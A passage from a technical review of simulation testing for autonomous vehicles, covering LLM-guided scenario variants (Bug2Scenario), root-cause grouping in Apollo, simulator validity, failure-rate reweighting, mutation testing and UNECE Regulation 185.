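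Developers can turn one crash into a family of regression tests, which they rerun after each change to see whether the old fault has returned. Suppose the ego vehicle hits a pedestrian because a parked van hides them and the planner brakes too late. Replacing the pedestrian with a cyclist could cause a crash for the same reason. Adding ice might also cause a crash, but if the car would have stopped on a dry road, the cause is different and the new scenario belongs to another family.

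The tool, also called Bug2Scenario, starts from a failure that DriveFuzz found. A language model generates a possible explanation for it from the scenario and the record of the run. The tool stores this as a pattern with four parts: the road users and objects involved, how they interact, the visible symptom, and the conditions that each variant must keep. The language model then suggests changes to the road users, route, puddles or weather. Fixed rules convert the suggestions into scenario files, which run with Autoware in CARLA.

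Cao and colleagues examined 1,000 DriveFuzz runs, of which 169 triggered at least one oracle. A manual audit found 13 cases in which DriveFuzz had recorded the wrong combination of labels, and the researchers marked 19 as uncertain. The labels describe a failure's symptoms rather than its cause, and they were wrong for about 8% of the failures.

The collection was also uneven, with red-light violations in 150 of the 169 cases and collisions in only 23. In the ScenarioFuzz tests, Autoware recognised no traffic lights in CARLA. If the same was true here, much of the collection may come from that one missing capability.

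For the main experiment, the researchers chose 30 failures, giving extra weight to the rarer kinds, and had six language models produce two variants of each, for a total of 360. For comparison, each model also produced one unguided variant of each failure, using only a summary of the scenario and its failure label. The researchers compared these 180 variants with the first guided variant each model produced for each failure. Two doctoral students reviewed the videos and available records for both sets.

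| Result | Bug2Scenario | Unguided language models |
|---|---|---|
| Variants | 180 | 180 |
| Triggered an oracle | 94 | 87 |
| Strictly preserved the mechanism | 65 | 53 |
| Borderline | 34 | 27 |
| Did not preserve it | 81 | 100 |

Many variants that triggered an oracle did not strictly preserve the mechanism of the original failure, which supports the central claim that a recurring label isn't enough to show that the mechanism is the same. In one case, the car originally collided with a road user in its path. An unguided variant produced a red-light violation instead, while Bug2Scenario kept the collision. At least five of the borderline variants triggered no oracle, presumably because the dangerous interaction remained but the car narrowly avoided a failure.

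The evidence that the guidance helps is weaker. The difference between 65 and 53 strictly preserved variants was not statistically significant (p = 0.104). It became significant only when the researchers included borderline cases, which raised the counts to 99 and 80 (p = 0.011). Those cases depend most on the reviewers' judgement, which Cao and colleagues acknowledge may vary. Their test also treats the 180 pairs as independent, although they come from only 30 original failures. Variants of the same failure probably tend to succeed or fail together, so the real uncertainty is likely larger than the p-values reflect.

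When the original failure involved a collision, the guidance didn't help with strict preservation. Bug2Scenario strictly preserved the mechanism in 8 of 72 variants, and the unguided models did so in 11. The gain came mainly from red-light violations, where Bug2Scenario strictly preserved the mechanism in 43 of 108 variants and the unguided models in 32. These groups are small and overlap, but developers have little reason to rely on the tool for crashes yet.

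It also worked much better on simple failures. Strict preservation was 63% when the original failure had one label and 6% when it had three. For the nine failures without a single strict success, the researchers gave the language model feedback over four more rounds. This recovered three of them, all by the second round. Longer histories recovered no more, partly because the original records were incomplete or contradictory.

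### Root causes and repairs in SafePlanner

Bug2Scenario starts with one failure and creates related ones, while *SafePlanner* (Kim, Han and colleagues, 2026; not the DriveFuzz group) traces many failures to a smaller number of causes. SafePlanner tested the planner in Apollo 7.0, using the source code to find which driving situations can follow one another. It combined 30 of these transitions with different movements by one other vehicle, then mutated that vehicle's position, manoeuvre and speed.

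The 20,635 tests produced 520 hazardous results, which included collisions, cars that stopped for too long and failures to complete the journey or an emergency manoeuvre. The researchers sorted these into 156 distinct cases by the type of failure, the vehicles' states and Apollo's internal messages, such as its reason for stopping. They then analysed the cases manually and found 15 root causes, 14 of them previously unknown.

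The internal messages help distinguish failures that look the same from outside, such as two cases in which the car stood still. In one, Apollo couldn't change lanes because the measured distance between the lane centres was 3.88 m, above its limit of 3.8 m. In the other, Apollo had placed an imaginary wall at a stop sign to make the car wait. It recalculated its route just after the front of the car had crossed the stop line, so it no longer treated the car as being at a stop sign and never removed the wall.

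A group's size is a poor measure of its importance. The largest group contained 88 failures to turn at a junction, while the smallest contained two collisions with a stationary vehicle, which are arguably worse. In the case Kim and colleagues describe, Apollo reliably detected the vehicle from about 20 m away and needed around 6.5 m to stop at full braking. But the part of the planner that smooths the path for comfort prevented it from braking that hard, so the crash was avoidable and the ego vehicle caused it.

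Kim and colleagues patched four of the 15 causes, which accounted for 186 of the 520 failures. The targeted problems disappeared, and the researchers saw no side effects. If one change removes every failure in a group, the failures probably share a cause. This is better evidence than similar videos or messages because it tests the proposed cause directly. The other 11 causes lack this confirmation. The researchers avoided repairs that needed new functions or changes to the path optimiser, since these would take more work or might break scenarios that Apollo already handled.

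Grouping by cause becomes difficult when a crash has more than one. In the collision with the stationary vehicle, unreliable detection at long range delayed the braking, which was then too gentle to stop the car in the remaining distance. Suppose crash A needs both faults, crash B only the late detection and crash C only the gentle braking. A shares a cause with B and with C, but B and C share no cause. "Shares a cause with" is therefore not transitive and doesn't divide failures into equivalence classes. Grouping crashes by their full set of causes does produce equivalence classes, but it puts A, B and C in three separate classes even though only two faults are involved.

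An end-to-end network may not output messages like Apollo's reason for stopping, and developers usually can't repair it by changing one condition. They can still group its failures by the visible interaction, as Bug2Scenario does, then retrain the network and rerun the whole group. If the failures disappear together, that is some evidence of a shared weakness, but retraining changes many behaviours at once, so it can't isolate a cause as precisely as a one-line code patch.

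## What the results say about a vehicle on the road

After removing the invalid crashes and grouping the rest, a tester has a list of ways the driving system fails in a simulator. This list is easy to overinterpret. A tester might make four claims based on it, each needing more evidence than the one before.

| Claim | What it needs |
|---|---|
| The system fails in this simulated scenario | A valid scenario, a sound oracle and repeated runs |
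| The same failure would occur on the road | Evidence that the simulator reproduces whatever caused the failure |
| The system fails at a given rate | A failure rate for each kind of situation, and how often each kind occurs in traffic |
| The system is safe enough | The rate and severity of failures, a limit on acceptable risk, and some account of situations nobody tested |

In the slippery-patch version of the pedestrian seed, the car was still moving at about 10 km/h when it reached the pedestrian. A few repeated runs can establish the first claim, but the others need evidence from outside the test suite.

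It is easier to show that a system is not safe enough than to show that it is. A single severe, avoidable failure that would also happen on the road may be sufficient evidence, even without a failure rate. Passes in simulation alone never show that a system is safe enough.

### From a simulated failure to a real one

A failure in simulation carries over to the road only if the simulator models its causes accurately. For example, a real fault in Behavior Agent's controller made it shoot forwards after a slippery patch, but whether a production car would do the same depends on its tyres and stability control.

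A simulator can therefore be good enough for one test and not for another. Steimle, Weber and Maurer (2021), in *Toward Generating Sufficiently Valid Test Case Results*, call a result "sufficiently valid" only with respect to a stated purpose. One of their examples is a test bench with two models of vehicle motion, a single-track model and a more complex double-track one. The single-track model merges the left and right wheels, which is probably adequate for braking in a straight line on a dry road. But if only the left wheels are on ice, the model can't show the car pulling to one side.

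According to Steimle and colleagues, experts commonly check validity by comparing graphs of simulated and measured data by eye, which seldom gives objective evidence. A stricter method is to drive the same manoeuvre on a proving ground, calculate the simulation's error, and accept the model if the error stays within a tolerance. In *Synthetic vs. Real*, Song, Bensoussan and Mousavi attribute such a method to Reisgys and colleagues.

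Testers can also use the size of the error to judge which passes to trust. In the pedestrian seed, a system with a half-second delay stops 5.8 m short of the pedestrian. Suppose track tests show that the real car needs up to 1.5 m more to stop than the simulated one. The real car would still stop at least 4.3 m short, so the pass remains valid. But if a mutation moves the pedestrian from 25 m to 20 m, the simulated car stops only 0.8 m short, and the real one might hit the pedestrian. Guided searches produce many such borderline scenarios, so their results are especially sensitive to small simulator errors.

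Perception in bad weather is much harder to validate than braking distance, which is easy to measure on a track. *Thirty-One Challenges in Testing Automated Vehicles* (Beringhoff, Greenyer and colleagues, 2022) reports how 13 experts described the state of testing at the time. One pointed out that rain or fog affects cameras, radar, lidar and ultrasonic sensors, and that a test bench needs a separate artificial signal for each. Several said that simulation couldn't yet replace road tests entirely. Song, Bensoussan and Mousavi cite a comparison by Stocco and colleagues that found gaps between driving in simulated and real environments.

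### Simulators that disagree

Comparing two simulators is cheaper than using a real car and can at least expose errors. If an AI component passes a scenario in one simulator and fails it in the other, at most one of the results matches what would happen on the road.

*SimFusion* (Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues, 2026) compared simple and detailed simulators on two driving systems. The first, Autoware Mini, is a smaller system related to Autoware, and was tested with a crossing pedestrian and a vehicle cutting in. The detailed simulator, CARLA, generated lidar data and modelled the car's physics. The simple one gave the system the exact position of every obstacle and used a single-track model of the car. The second system, a motion planner called FrenetiX, changed lanes on a highway in the detailed simulator BeamNG and the simple simulator CommonRoad.

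In 592 scenarios, the simulators gave the same verdict 78.5% of the time for one system and 62.3% for the other. The paper is inconsistent about which system had the higher figure. The text reports it for Autoware Mini, but the precision and recall values in a footnote imply that it belongs to FrenetiX. The text also describes missed failures as much more common than false alarms in the simple simulators, but the footnote implies the reverse.

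On either reading, the simple simulators were poor predictors of failure. Only 1.7% of scenarios produced a failure in both simulators. By the footnote's figures, a program that passed every scenario would have agreed with the detailed simulator more often than the simple one did. When most scenarios are easy, two simulators can therefore agree often even if one is bad at finding failures.

The researchers used these comparisons to train a classifier that predicts whether the two simulators will agree. Their tool, SimFusion, runs a mutated scenario in the simple simulator if the classifier predicts agreement with at least moderate confidence (a score above 0.8). Otherwise, it uses the detailed one. The researchers gave each method the same amount of time and counted only failures that the detailed simulator confirmed. The table shows averages over six runs.

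| Test | Simple simulator only | Detailed simulator only | SimFusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crossing pedestrian | 17 failures in 663 tests | 76 in 360 | 247 in 410 |
| Cut-in | 0 in 613 | 129 in 320 | 177 in 305 |
| Highway lane change | 6 in 273 | 16 in 70 | 44 in 118 |

A tester who used only the simple simulator for the cut-in would have run more than 600 tests and found no failure that the detailed simulator confirmed. The simple simulator leaves out the sensor and physics errors that many failures depend on.

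SimFusion also missed failures. When Sorokin and colleagues took a sample of the scenarios that had passed in the simple simulator and reran them in the detailed one, 20% failed for the crossing pedestrian and 16% for FrenetiX. The classifier had predicted that the simulators would agree on these scenarios, so a pass in a simple simulator needs checking even when a model predicts that it is reliable.

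The classifier may also contribute less than the researchers suggest. SimFusion's advantage over choosing the simulator at random was 17% for Autoware and 22% for FrenetiX. Its advantage over using the detailed simulator alone was much larger in the pedestrian and highway tests, so most of the gain in those tests seems to come from mixing the two simulators.

The experiment treats the detailed simulator as ground truth. Both driving systems run on research vehicles, a Lexus in Tartu and a Volkswagen van in Munich, but the study didn't compare its results with either vehicle's behavior. Two simulators could therefore agree on every scenario and both be wrong about how a real vehicle behaves with wet brakes, for example.

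### Testing components alone

To apply a component test's result to a vehicle on the road, the tester also has to know how the rest of the system responds to the component's errors. Ul Haq and colleagues' comparison of steering networks showed that a network can do well on recorded images and still fail seriously in a closed loop.

The pedestrian seed shows why the two kinds of test can give different results. At 20 frames a second, each frame that the detector misses at the start delays braking by 0.05 seconds, or 0.7 m, the same delay as one step of fog in the earlier example. The system can miss eight frames and still stop in time, but not nine. A component test that counts every missed frame as an error will report many errors that do no harm in this scenario. A test that passes a detector for getting 95% of frames right could miss the dangerous case, because nine missed frames in a row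 are less than 5% of a ten-second recording.

Shin (2026), in *Towards Safety-Aware Mutation Testing for Autonomous Driving Systems*, argues more generally that component reliability isn't the same as system safety. In his example, glare makes the perception stage label a pedestrian as a shadow, and the planner follows its rule to drive through shadows. Perception can be trained further but will never be perfect, so Shin would also change how the two stages interact. Perception would pass on its uncertainty, and the planner wouldn't maintain speed when confidence is low.

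Shin gives no data for this argument, but Autoware's failure to brake for a car that its perception stage had correctly identified supports it.

### Failure rates and reweighting

Even if a tester has good evidence that the simulated failures would also occur on the road, the share of runs that fail isn't the failure rate in traffic, because mutation makes difficult situations far more common in the tests than on the road.

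In a hypothetical test suite, half the runs are on ice, although only 1% of real driving is. The system fails in 10% of the runs on ice and 0.1% of the others.

| | Share of runs | Share of driving | Failure rate | Added to the suite's rate | Added to the road rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ice | 50% | 1% | 10% | 5% | 0.1% |
| No ice | 50% | 99% | 0.1% | 0.05% | 0.099% |
| Total | | | | 5.05% | 0.199% |

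The suite's failure rate is about 25 times the road rate, although both use the same results. To correct for this, the tester weights the failure rate of each class of situation by its share of driving:

$$F_{road}=\sum_i p_i f_i$$

Here pᵢ is the share of driving in class i, and fᵢ is the system's failure rate in that class. The same correction works for individual runs. If qᵢ is the share of runs in class i, each run gets the weight pᵢ/qᵢ, which is 0.02 for a run on ice and 1.98 for any other. In 10,000 runs there would be about 500 failures on ice and five elsewhere:

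$$\frac{500\times 0.02+5\times 1.98}{10{,}000}=0.00199$$

Half of this estimate is based on five failures. A count of five could occur by chance with a true average anywhere from about 1.6 to 11.7, so the road rate could be between roughly 0.13% and 0.33%. A suite full of rare hazards gives the tester little information about ordinary driving.

Reweighting also needs several things that mutation tools don't supply. The tester has to know how common each class is on the road. If ice made up 2% of driving instead of 1%, the estimated failure rate would rise from 0.2% to 0.3%. The suite must also include every class that occurs on the road, because reweighting can't estimate a failure rate for dark traffic signals if no run included one.

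The runs within each class must also be typical of that class. A guided search breaks this condition by design, because it keeps mutating the icy scenarios in which the car nearly crashed. The system might fail in 10% of the resulting scenarios but in only 1% of icy drives chosen at random. A tester who wants a failure rate therefore needs a second suite, drawn at random from realistic conditions. The search is still useful for finding faults.

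Crash reports give the wrong frequencies for the formula, which requires the conditions of all driving, including drives on which nothing happened. In the ice example, half the failures on the road happen on ice, so ice would appear in about half the crash reports. Using that share as the weight would give an estimate of about 5.1%, even higher than the uncorrected one.

Researchers can use crash reports to check whether a generated suite resembles real crashes. Song and colleagues compared reports of autonomous vehicle collisions in California with DeepScenario, a public set of 33,530 simulated scenarios in which Apollo had 1,050 collisions. They looked at weather, lighting, road surface, road conditions and type of collision. The mix of these attributes differed significantly between the two sets, although individual simulated collisions were often similar to real ones. A suite can therefore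 contain realistic crashes but in unrealistic proportions. The share of DeepScenario's runs that ended in a collision, 3.1%, is also not an estimate of how often Apollo would crash in traffic.

Accident statistics usually count crashes per mile or kilometre, but a scenario has no natural length. One expert interviewed by Beringhoff and colleagues considered converting between scenarios and mileage the biggest challenge. In principle, the tester multiplies how often a situation arises per kilometre by the failure rate in that situation. If a pedestrian steps out once in 1,000 km and the system fails in 1% of such cases, it fails once in 100,000 km. It is difficult to do this for every situation that matters without counting overlapping ones twice.

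### How the suite changes the picture

The choice of scenarios can also change which systems look good. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Four End-to-End AI Autopilots* (Li, Sifakis and colleagues, 2025) compares two evaluations of Transfuser, InterFuser, MILE and LMDrive. One is the CARLA Leaderboard, which gives driving systems numerical scores. The other uses "critical configurations", starting positions from which a safe manoeuvre exists but is difficult.

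They calculate these positions from the vehicles' braking and acceleration. Suppose the ego vehicle has to give way at a crossing and needs 4 seconds to clear it. Another car approaching at the 50 km/h limit covers 55.6 m in that time, so the tester places it about 56 m away. The ego vehicle starts at the last point from which it can still stop. From there it can either wait or cross safely, so a crash means it failed to do either.

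The two evaluations gave significantly different results for the four systems, which Li and colleagues attribute to differences in how each evaluation chooses test cases and assesses risk. Critical configurations are good evidence for the first claim, because a safe option always exists in them, but they don't show how often a system will meet such situations. Li and colleagues consider scenarios that represent real ones essential for estimating overall risk.

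Such an estimate usually includes severity, by multiplying the probability of each hazard by a number for the harm it causes. In the ice example, failures on ice and failures elsewhere are about equally common on the road. If the failures on ice were mostly bumps at 10 km/h and those elsewhere were collisions at 50 km/h, the failures elsewhere would account for most of the risk.

### What a run of passes shows

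A suite with no failures doesn't show that the failure rate is zero, but it can put an upper limit on it. If the true rate is p, the chance that n independent runs all pass is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with the result, the tester sets this chance to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad p\approx\frac{-\ln 0.05}{n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

After 300 passes, the upper limit on the failure rate is about 1%, and after 1,000 it is about 0.3%. The tester would need about three million passes to support a claim of less than one failure in a million situations.

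The limit applies only to the population the runs were drawn from. If the runs have the same shares of ice and other conditions as the suite, 1,000 passes limit the failure rate for that mixture to 0.3%. Half the runs were on ice, so the limit for real driving is about twice as high, at 0.6%.

The runs must also be independent, which variants of one seed are not. Fifty versions of the pedestrian scenario share a street, a map and a type of danger. If the system handles one, it will probably handle most of the others, so the fiftieth pass adds little evidence. In the extreme case, a tester who ran an identical scenario 1,000 times in a perfectly repeatable simulator would learn nothing more after the first run.

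Survey statisticians have a similar problem when they interview several people from the same household. They use a correction that gives a rough idea of the loss here:

$$n_{eff}=\frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

Here m is the number of variants per seed, and ρ measures how strongly the results of variants from the same seed go together, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (always the same result). For 1,000 passes from 20 seeds with 50 variants each:

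| ρ | Equivalent number of independent runs | Upper limit on the failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 0.2 | 93 | 3.2% |
| 0.5 | 39 | 7.4% |
| 1 | 20 | 14% |

Even a modest correlation makes the limit about ten times weaker. The tester can't estimate ρ from a suite in which everything passed, because the results don't vary. The safest sample size to use is the number of seeds, but this gives a limit only if the seeds are a random sample of real driving rather than hand-picked.

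The formula doesn't apply to a guided search either, since each new scenario depends on earlier results. If a good search runs for a week and finds no failures, that is encouraging, but we can't calculate a failure rate from it.

### Planted faults as a measure of the suite

A test run that finds no failures is more convincing if the test suite would have detected a fault. Testers can check this by program mutation, deliberately adding faults to the driving system, as in several of the experiments on equivalence classes.

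Shin proposes planting the faults in the messages between modules instead of in the code or the networks. For example, a program could intercept the perception module's output and remove one vehicle between the second and third seconds of a run. Other faults could add an obstacle that isn't there or shift the box around a real one. He would derive these faults from a hazard analysis, which starts with the accidents to prevent and works back to the commands that could cause them.

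The proposal distinguishes two ways in which a scenario can detect, or "kill", a planted fault. In a weak kill, the fault changes the steering, throttle or brakes, but the outcome is just as safe as before. In a strong kill, the car violates a safety requirement that it met without the fault. The score of a suite is then

$$\frac{\text{faults strongly killed}}{\text{all planted faults}-\text{equivalent faults}}$$

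where an equivalent fault is one that can't affect the result.

In the pedestrian seed, a fault that hides the pedestrian for the first eight frames is only weakly killed, because the car brakes later but still stops. A fault that lasts nine frames is strongly killed. If a mutation operator moves the pedestrian from 25 m to 21 m, the margin shrinks to 1.8 m, and a fault of three frames causes a collision. Mutated scenarios near the system's limits are worth including because they can detect smaller faults.

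Shin treats a fault as equivalent if it doesn't change the car's commands in any scenario in the suite. If the suite had no pedestrians, every fault in pedestrian detection would therefore count as equivalent and be removed from the score. The suite would then get full marks partly because it didn't test for pedestrians. Testers could reduce this problem by checking equivalence with a much larger set of scenarios than the suite they are scoring.

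The score can also understate how good a suite is. Any fault that changes the commands counts as one that a good suite must strongly kill, but moving a detected car by 1 cm may alter the steering slightly and never cause an accident in any realistic scenario. In that case, no suite could reach a full score. Random variation in the simulator makes this worse, because commands differ between runs even without a fault. Shin recognises the problem of variation and suggests statistical thresholds over repeated runs.

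No experiment has yet tested the proposal, which depends on the coupling effect, the hypothesis that tests which detect simple planted faults will also detect complicated real ones. Researchers have found evidence for this in conventional software, but Shin says they still need to establish it for driving systems. Until then, a high score is evidence only that a suite can detect the kinds of fault that were planted. A system can pass an adequate suite and still fail in a scenario outside it, so passing doesn't show that the system satisfies the defined safety requirements, although Shin writes that it does.

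### What practitioners said in 2026

Most of the methods described so far come from universities. In *From Research to Practice*, Song, Nouri and colleagues (2026) asked 21 practitioners at one established car company what they needed and what they thought of recent research. Four of the practitioners first proposed 12 open questions about testing, and five rated the questions from 1 to 5.

Two questions tied for first with 4.40. One was how the move from modular to end-to-end systems changes testing, and the other was how to argue that an end-to-end system has been tested completely. The credibility of simulation, including the gap between simulation and the road, came next with 4.20. With five raters, that difference is one point from one person.

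The researchers then looked for papers on the top two questions. Of the 17 they selected, 16 were about generating critical scenarios and only one was about completeness. Research has therefore focused on finding failures, although the practitioners were at least as concerned about knowing when they could stop looking for them.

The practitioners liked many of the methods but couldn't readily use some of them. AutoFuzz, for example, generates and mutates scenarios freely, but many of the company's scenarios are recorded logs that its engineers can't fully search or modify. A log contains sensor recordings from places where the car drove, so to move a pedestrian 3 m closer, an engineer would have to change every camera image and lidar scan consistently or rebuild the scene in a simulator. Operators that edit a field in a scenario file won't work until someone has done this.

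The practitioners' other main concern was realism. They doubted that tiny changes to individual pixels resemble anything a camera would record. They also questioned two methods that search for violations of requirements such as speed limits, because the resulting scenarios might not be plausible. They thought highly of critical configurations, which expose differences between systems close to the limits of safe driving. CoCoMagic, which compares two versions of a system, suited their regression testing, where a developer can learn that an update made the outcome of a simulated scenario worse without knowing how common the scenario is.

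In one case, the practitioners supplied evidence from outside the simulator. One of the papers describes patterns on a pedestrian's T-shirt that mislead an end-to-end system. The practitioners had seen similar problems in practice, where the system missed part or all of a person because the colour of their clothes blended into the background. Transfuser's failure to detect red objects in CARLA may still have its own cause, but this general kind of failure also happens outside simulation.

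SuS&ApMCMC, a 2025 method, estimates a failure rate directly. It first learns from recordings how often different car-following situations occur. It then breaks a rare failure into a series of less rare steps and multiplies their probabilities. For example, if one situation in ten is slightly risky, one in ten of those is more serious, and so on for four steps, the failure has a probability of one in 10,000. The tester can estimate each step's probability from far fewer runs than it would take to observe the failure itself.

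The company that Song and colleagues studied already used similar techniques. Its practitioners said the difficulty is the number of parameters. Ten fields with only five values each give almost ten million combinations, and the tester has to learn how common they are in traffic. The study covered only this company, so others may have better tools or different priorities.

### Simulation evidence in type approval

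Regulators have to decide about the fourth claim without waiting for a perfect estimate. On 24 June 2026, the vehicle regulation forum of the UN Economic Commission for Europe adopted the first international regulation for fully driverless systems (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*, 2026). It is UN Regulation No. 185, according to the vehicle rules database GlobalAutoRegs (2026).

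The new rules allow simulation, but test environments, including virtual tools, must meet strict credibility criteria, according to UN News (2026). A manufacturer would therefore need to show that its simulator is credible, as well as that the system passed in it. The corresponding part of the earlier draft also applied to track and real-world tests, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*.

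Simulation is also only one part of the evidence. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), a parallel global technical regulation calls for virtual, track and real-world testing, followed by monitoring of vehicles in use. According to Song, Bensoussan and Mousavi, European type-approval rules require tests of critical scenarios that are reasonably foreseeable as well as those observed in traffic. Mutation is a natural way to produce the foreseeable scenarios.

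The manufacturer brings the evidence together in a safety case, a structured argument that the system is free from unreasonable risk. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's analysis of the draft global regulation, notes that the draft doesn't prescribe a single performance metric. The draft therefore sets no fixed share of mutated scenarios that a system has to pass.

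In a safety case, the results from the pedestrian seed might support a narrow claim, such as "the car stops for a pedestrian who steps out 25 m ahead on a dry road". The manufacturer could cite the mutated scenarios as evidence that the result holds for different clothes, heights and lighting. Track tests would show that the simulator's braking error is smaller than the margin. Data from vehicles in use could show how often pedestrians step out at such distances, if the manufacturer records ordinary encounters as well as incidents.

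How credible a simulation must be is still partly a matter of interpretation. A separate guidance document, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations*, gives explanations and examples alongside the regulatory text, including the parts on simulation. Regulators are also considering virtual tests as an optional alternative to physical ones in other UN vehicle rules. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a workshop on this discussed a proposal based on Regulation 185 but did not settle how to define levels of credibility or handle uncertainties and safety margins.
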